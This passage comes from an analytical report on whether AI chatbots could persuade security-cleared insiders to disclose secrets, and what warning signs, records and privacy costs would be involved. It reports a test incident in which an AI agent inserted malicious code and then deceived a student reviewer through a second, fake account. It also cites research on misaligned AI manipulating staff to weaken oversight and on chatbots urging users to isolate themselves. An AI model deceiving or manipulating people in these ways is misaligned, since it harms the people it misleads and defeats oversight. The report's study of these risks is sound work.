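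SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the agent had wrongly connected the developer with the simulated network because of an email domain. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent used its first account to argue with him and claim that the harmful part was left over from private testing. It then used a second account to pose as an independent user who had reviewed the code and found it useful.

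Demir didn't know that he was arguing with an AI, and the fake accounts made him doubt his conclusion that the code was malicious. He ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that he was right, and the maintainer rejected it. An employee has no equivalent way to test an online partner's professions of love.

The agent also asked for something quite different from espionage. It hid the harm and asked the maintainer to approve what looked like an ordinary improvement, so he could have helped without knowingly betraying anyone. Slater and Thompson, by contrast, knew they were giving away classified information.

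Such behavior was uncommon in the test. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, and errors in the instructions made the task look impossible in some runs. AISI is also unsure how far the agent treated the people it contacted as real rather than as part of the exercise.

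### Whose aims does the AI serve?

AISI set the goal in its test, and the agent added only the deception on its own. This case differs from an AI system seeking secrets for its own purposes, but it differs even more from a foreign intelligence service using AI to write its messages.

In June 2026, the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that China was recruiting spies through LinkedIn and similar sites. Semafor's *Intelligence alliance warns of China's spy recruiting efforts* reports concern that Beijing is using AI to flood recruitment sites with deceptive offers. China denies the accusations.

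Outlook India's *How China Is Allegedly Using LinkedIn & Others To Recruit Government Insiders* describes how fake consultancies advertise for analysts, sift the applicants' résumés for useful access, interview them online and pay up to $1,000 for a report. Many applicants think they are working for a real research body. Pressure for non-public information comes later. AI could make the early steps cheaper, but a government still chooses the targets, pays them and receives what they produce.

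### Has an AI persuaded an insider to disclose secrets?

No case of an AI system persuading someone to commit espionage appears to be publicly known as of late 2026. OODA Loop's *Chatbot Honeypot* (2023), published a few months after Jack Teixeira's arrest, described the risk that AI companions could pose to national security but did not report an actual incident.

In the closest case, federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, in October 2026 over a recording device hidden in an executive conference room. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*, prosecutors allege that someone used a chatbot account associated with his spouse to ask how to build and conceal such a device. They do not claim that the chatbot suggested the plan or talked him into it.

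Alfozan's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character". In Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, the lawyer points out that prosecutors charged Alfozan only under a recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. According to Mint, OpenAI's warnings to its staff are about approaches by people, such as strangers who offer money or attempt seduction.

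In a leak case from the same month that also involved a human relationship, prosecutors charged Ian Brinksman with giving classified information to his girlfriend, who published a newsletter, according to The Straits Times' *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack* (2026). The article doesn't mention AI playing any part.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened. Someone could talk to a chatbot on a private phone for months without their employer knowing, and prosecutors can prove a disclosure without establishing who or what first suggested it. They may not even say who the defendant was talking to, as in Slater's case.

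## Would an insider persuaded by an AI show the classic signs?

No insider is publicly known to have disclosed secrets because an AI system persuaded them, so any answer is an inference. The closest evidence is about spies who were persuaded by other people and chatbot users who say their conversations harmed them.

Published work mostly deals with related questions. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) and *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) treat the AI system itself as the insider, since it has trusted access that it might misuse. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system working inside an AI company might manipulate employees to weaken human oversight, and that this risk has received little attention.

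Two works on espionage discuss AI as a recruiter's tool. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US research organization, predicts that one system could hold hundreds of recruitment conversations at once. It says winning the trust needed for betrayal is a process "that an algorithm cannot perform", but elsewhere it predicts that AI will build "rapport and trust" with targets. Mulligan, a former CIA case officer, is less doubtful in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), writing that AI already rivals humans at persuasion in "specific, bounded settings". Neither work addresses which warning signs the target would show.

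### Sorting the signs by cause

The classic signs have different causes, and an AI persuader would affect each kind differently.

| Cause | Typical signs | Likely effect of an AI persuader |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own troubles | Debt, divorce, a grievance, drinking | Depends on whom the AI can persuade |
| Dealings with a recruiter | Foreign contacts, travel, payment, unexplained affluence | Could largely disappear |
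| The act itself | Unusual searches, copying, removal of files | Should remain |

Recruiter signs arise because two people have to meet, exchange money or stay in touch. An AI can persuade an employee without a meeting or travel. Shaw and Sellers count contact with hostile groups as a risk, whether it is in person, by telephone or digital. But an ordinary commercial chatbot doesn't belong to a hostile group, so an employee who talked to one would have no foreign contact to report.

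The classic signs had already become less reliable before AI. David Slater gave secrets to someone he knew only through messages, and about two-thirds of the offenders who began in 1990 or later received no money. An AI persuader would therefore make the signs even less reliable.

Signs of a recruiter could also appear later in the process. In a fictional operation described by SCSP, an AI makes the first approach, then a human officer takes over and meets the target in person. If a foreign service worked this way, investigators might still find a meeting or a payment, but only after most of the persuasion was done. An AI system that acted for no government might never arrange a meeting or a payment.

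An insider persuaded by an AI should still show the signs of the act, because the employee has to find the information and get it out. Shaw and Sellers list research, rehearsals, and attempts to obtain, copy and transfer information among the preparations for a hostile act. Mariam Thompson opened dozens of files that she didn't need for her work, and the computer records would have looked the same if the request had come from a chatbot.

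This does not help with someone like Slater, who learned secrets at briefings he attended for his job. Signs of the espionage itself also tend to appear late, so earlier warning would have to come from the person's own life.

### Three hypotheses and an imagined analyst

AI persuasion might work mainly on people already in crisis. It might instead work on stable people through argument, and they would then resemble spies who acted from belief. A long relationship with an AI might also change how people behave and produce its own warning signs.

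| | Crisis | Argument | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversations | More debt, family trouble or grievances than similar colleagues | No more trouble than similar colleagues | Little unusual trouble, except perhaps loneliness |
| During the conversations | Existing troubles continue or get worse | Views change on one subject, but work stays good | Secrecy about the chatbot, withdrawal, rapid changes of conviction |
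| Evidence against | Persuaded people had no more trouble beforehand than colleagues | They already held the views, or were in crisis | The withdrawal came before the chatbot |

More than one of these hypotheses could be true of the same person. A lonely employee in debt might become attached to a chatbot and also find its arguments convincing. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know the order of events.

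Ruth, an invented analyst with a Top Secret clearance, has covered the same foreign war for eight years. In March she starts talking to a chatbot on her own phone every evening. In November, at its urging, she copies classified reports she doesn't need for her work and passes them on. An audit of her computer in November would find the same thing under every hypothesis, but the hypotheses differ on what people could have noticed before then.

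### If AI persuades people in crisis

Suppose Ruth separates from her husband in January, takes on debts and misses a promotion. She begins drinking and arriving late. She turns to the chatbot because she can't sleep, and it agrees that her office has treated her badly.

A credit check would find the debts, and her supervisor would know about the lateness. The critical-pathway model would fit her well. PERSEREC's six-month limit would fit less well, because it would exclude the separation that started her crisis, which came ten months before the disclosure. Her debts would count if she still had them. If AI persuasion is slow, researchers should also look at the months before the first long conversation.

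The largest set of relevant accounts concerns harm to mental health. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports that a support group collected, 95 from users and 90 from people who knew them. Raters found descriptions consistent with delusional beliefs in 102 of the reports. These accounts offer some clues about who is vulnerable to a chatbot's influence, but they are not evidence about espionage.

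About a third of the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. The figure was 54.7 percent among users who wrote their own reports and 8.9 percent in reports by others. The form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the lower figure probably misses many. Nearly half of the users who wrote their own reports mentioned no diagnosis, although some may have had one or been in another kind of crisis.

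*Manipulating minds*, a RAND study by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer, examines similar cases. RAND found 49 documented cases, according to Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*. Most involved people with earlier mental health conditions, according to HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security*. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the researcher Chancellor says that AI can start a downward spiral but doesn't create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions.

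Jaswant Singh Chail, the Windsor Castle intruder, was also deeply troubled before he used a chatbot. His case differs from Ruth's because she would have to accept a plan that wasn't her own. The people the CIA officer LeTellier recruited are a closer comparison, although he picked them because they were under strain.

People in crisis could also be overrepresented among those persuaded simply because they talk to chatbots more. Suppose 10 of 100 employees are in crisis and spend five hours a week with a chatbot, while the other 90 spend one hour. If each hour is equally likely to persuade anyone, about 36 percent of those persuaded will be in crisis, even though being in crisis made nobody easier to persuade. To support the crisis hypothesis fully, researchers would have to compare people who had spent similar amounts of time with similar chatbots.

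### If AI persuades stable people through argument

Now suppose Ruth's marriage is happy, her finances are sound and her appraisals are excellent. She asks the chatbot about the war, and it gives her casualty figures, legal opinions and an answer to every objection. By November she believes that her government is hiding crimes and that releasing the reports is her duty.

Her colleagues might remember one sharp remark in a meeting, but they would have had no reason to report it, because analysts are supposed to disagree about policy. A PERSEREC coder would later record belief as her motive and probably no personal crisis.

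Ana Montes is the closest human parallel to an insider persuaded by an AI, but she and Kendall Myers both held strong political views before they agreed to work for Cuba. Their cases suggest that a recruiter can turn existing beliefs into action, but don't show that a recruiter can create them in someone who disagrees.

The persuasion experiments support the same conclusion, since the extra petition signatures came mainly from existing supporters and most of the change in opinion faded. The chatbot would have had less persuading to do if Ruth already had doubts about the war in March. Otherwise, it would have had to change her mind, keep it changed until November, and then persuade her to commit a serious crime.

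People can have such doubts without sympathizing with a foreign country. Mulligan writes that many potential sources who work on AI feel conflicted about their work, and that some see competition with China as trivial beside the risk to humanity. Someone like this could strongly object to what their employer is doing while having a good job and no debts. If employers treated such concerns as a warning sign, they would discourage people from raising real safety problems.

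Ruth's emails and notes from before March would be the best evidence. If they showed that she had supported the policy without serious doubts and had no unusual troubles, her case would favor the argument hypothesis. If they showed that she had been quietly angry about the war for years, she would already have been a sympathizer before she used the chatbot. Her colleagues might describe her in much the same way in both cases.

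### If the relationship produces new signs

In another version, Ruth is settled but a little lonely, and the conversations begin as a pleasant habit. By July she stays up late to talk to the chatbot and has stopped having lunch with her colleagues. She tells her husband she is messaging a friend from work. In September she denounces a policy she had defended for eight years. By November she is afraid of losing the chatbot if she refuses to help.

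People would notice these changes mainly by comparing Ruth with how she used to be. A new supervisor might think she was quiet, while a colleague of eight years might find her almost unrecognizable. Someone who had always eaten alone would show less of a change.

Some records from heavy users are consistent with this account. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship tended to come before much longer stretches of conversation and to appear near messages in which the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Affection might have kept people talking, or people who were already attached might have talked longer and expressed more affection.

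A chatbot may also encourage withdrawal directly. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes a man, emotionally fragile after a breakup, whose chatbot advised him to cut all his social ties. A chatbot encouraged another user, who had bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder, to cut off people who were trying to help. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested chatbots on 677 conversation histories from 18 people's transcripts and found that current models still showed behaviors typical of delusional spirals.

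Of the reports Morrin and colleagues studied, 56.8 percent described isolation, 33.0 percent the breakdown of a relationship and 16.8 percent the loss of a job. But isolation appeared in 84.4 percent of the reports by other people and only 30.5 percent of users' own. The form for relatives and friends included a direct question about whether the person had withdrawn, which may explain part of the gap. Relatives may also have noticed a change that the user didn't recognize, or written only about the worst cases. The figures can't show how often isolation came first.

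These users are probably also easier to notice than a persuaded insider would be. Someone who is hospitalized or loses a job may also lose access to secrets. According to HSToday, RAND considered near-term cases unlikely to affect people in key national security roles and was more concerned about deliberate attempts to manipulate particular people.

The closest human comparison is Mariam Thompson, who feared losing the man she had met online. Public accounts don't describe her withdrawing from colleagues or suddenly changing her convictions.

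PERSEREC's files record a radical change in behavior beforehand for only 16 of 209 offenders, which is limited support for the idea that such changes are visible. Even allowing for gaps in the sources, that is too few to assume that most people under a persuader's influence would change in ways their coworkers could see.

Ruth's behavior would also have many innocent explanations. An employee who stops going to lunch and guards her phone may be depressed, looking for another job or having an affair. A supervisor could ask how she was and offer help without mentioning espionage. That might interrupt the process under either this hypothesis or the crisis one, but it would be less effective if Ruth was happy and had come to believe she was right.

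### Why heavy chatbot use is a poor sign

All three versions of Ruth use a chatbot heavily, but an employer who looked for heavy users would probably flag many other people too. OpenAI alone cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, or about one person in seven worldwide. Not all weekly users are heavy users, but even 1% of them would be 12 million people.

More personal uses are common too. Moore and colleagues cite national surveys in which 16 percent of US adults said they had used AI for social companionship and 24 percent reported using chatbots for mental health. The base-rate method shows that neither use would reveal much about an employee. The table assumes that AI has persuaded 10 of 4 million people with clearances, that all 10 show the sign, and that everyone else uses chatbots at the same rates as the surveyed adults.

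| Sign | Persuaded insiders flagged | Others flagged | Chance that a flagged person is one of the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign needed | 10 | 4,000,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Has used AI for companionship | 10 | 640,000 | 1 in 64,000 |
| Has used a chatbot for mental health | 10 | 960,000 | 1 in 96,000 |

The true results would be worse if some of the 10 had been persuaded by argument and had never used a chatbot for either purpose. Cleared employees may also differ from other adults. Long hours with an AI will become harder to interpret as agencies adopt AI for their own work. Graves reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency would have AI co-workers in its analytic platforms within a couple of years.

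Secrecy about chatbot use might be less common than the use itself, but it can have innocent reasons, such as embarrassment about a digital companion or a wish to keep a medical problem private. No published figure appears to show how many cleared employees hide their chatbot use. Without one, it is hard to judge how useful secrecy is as a warning sign, as is true of debt in PERSEREC's files.

Combining signs would help more. Suppose five of the 10 persuaded insiders, and one in 10,000 other employees, used a chatbot heavily, withdrew from colleagues and searched for files outside their jobs. Flagging everyone who did all three would identify 405 people, one in 81 of them a persuaded insider. Most of the improvement would come from the searches, which a security office can check without knowing anything about chatbots.

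Mulligan describes a similar problem in surveillance. Many people drop paper cups in the street, and very occasionally one of them is an intelligence officer leaving something for a source. A security service can't investigate every piece of litter, but it can look closely at litter dropped by a suspected officer. Likewise, an employee's chatbot use might be worth examining once investigators had other evidence about that person.

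### Could conversation records replace coworkers as witnesses?

If an AI persuaded Ruth in private, her coworkers would not have heard the conversations, but dated records might contain all of them. The records could show when she first expressed doubts, who first mentioned classified information and whether she refused at first. PERSEREC's researchers rarely have such evidence. Thomas Dolce, for example, couldn't remember whether he began spying before or after his mother's death.

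Complete records could therefore help test the three hypotheses. An investigator could compare the date of Ruth's separation with that of her first long conversation with the chatbot, or see whether her opinions changed before or after it argued with her. The investigator would still need to check the records against other sources, because a person may exaggerate to a chatbot, play a role or describe a grievance that they don't act on.

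Using records to find an insider in advance would be much harder. Moore and colleagues had a language model label messages using 28 categories, such as romantic interest and delusional thinking. Its agreement with the researchers' own labels on 560 messages was 0.566, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. That was close to the 0.613 agreement among the researchers. They present the tool as a way to describe conversations, not to detect delusional ones, and none of the categories measures willingness to betray an employer.

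They also excluded records that showed no evidence of delusions, so their sample can't show how often the same messages appear in harmless conversations. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford plan to compare chat logs with patients' treatment records, hoping to find markers that could predict a mental health crisis, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. One of the researchers, Sarma, says they still "need data to establish those decision points". A marker for espionage would be much harder to develop, because there are no known cases of an AI persuading an insider to spy.

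Access to the records would depend on who ran the AI. An agency can keep records from the AI tools it provides, and a court might order a company to hand over conversations with its chatbot. A foreign service that ran its own system would have no reason to cooperate, so records would be hardest to get in the kind of deliberate operation that worries RAND most.

People also behave differently when they know someone is watching. Graves warns that a monitoring channel is "only as good as the subject's inability to perform for it". She is writing about AI systems, but the warning applies to employees too. The friendly tone of Ruth's conversations would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong if she knew her agency read them.

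Relatives may be better witnesses than coworkers or records. In the study by Morrin and colleagues, 67 of the 90 reports by other people came from partners or first-degree relatives, and only eight came from friends. The support group's form was aimed partly at families, so these counts don't measure who notices most. But the pattern fits the older finding that former spouses gave investigators relevant information far more often than coworkers did. Ruth's husband might see her talking to her phone at two in the morning, while her colleagues would see only that she was tired.

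### The cost to privacy

A coworker who reports Ruth can describe only what they saw. Her conversation records could include details about her health, marriage and political doubts, and things she had told nobody else. The records might also contain private information about her husband and friends, who never agreed to any monitoring.

If an agency scanned the conversations of all 4 million cleared people and wrongly flagged only one person in 1,000, investigators would have to read the private conversations of about 4,000 loyal employees. At the rate in the national survey, about 960,000 cleared people would have used a chatbot for mental health. Many might stop if they thought their employer was reading their conversations. Some service members already avoid treatment because they fear for their careers, and monitoring could take away another source of help without leading them to a doctor.

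Companies already make limited exceptions to privacy. Moore and colleagues note that in August 2025 OpenAI described sending conversations for human review when a user indicates a risk of physical harm. A company could also send conversations for review when its own chatbot asks for classified information. The chatbot's conduct would trigger the review, not the user's mood or opinions, though reviewers would still read some innocent conversations about fiction, history or news.

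Investigators could also wait to seek records until other evidence, such as an unexplained search for files, pointed to a particular person. An independent official could limit the request to certain dates and subjects. The request would come too late to prevent Ruth's first search, but it might stop a longer series of disclosures and would leave most employees' conversations alone.

An even less intrusive approach would be to ask employees to report any AI system that requests secrets, just as the Army asks soldiers to report such requests from people. The agency could promise not to punish employees for embarrassing conversations they report promptly. Ruth might report the request if it surprised her. She would be much less likely to if she had come to agree with it, or was afraid that reporting the chatbot would mean losing it.
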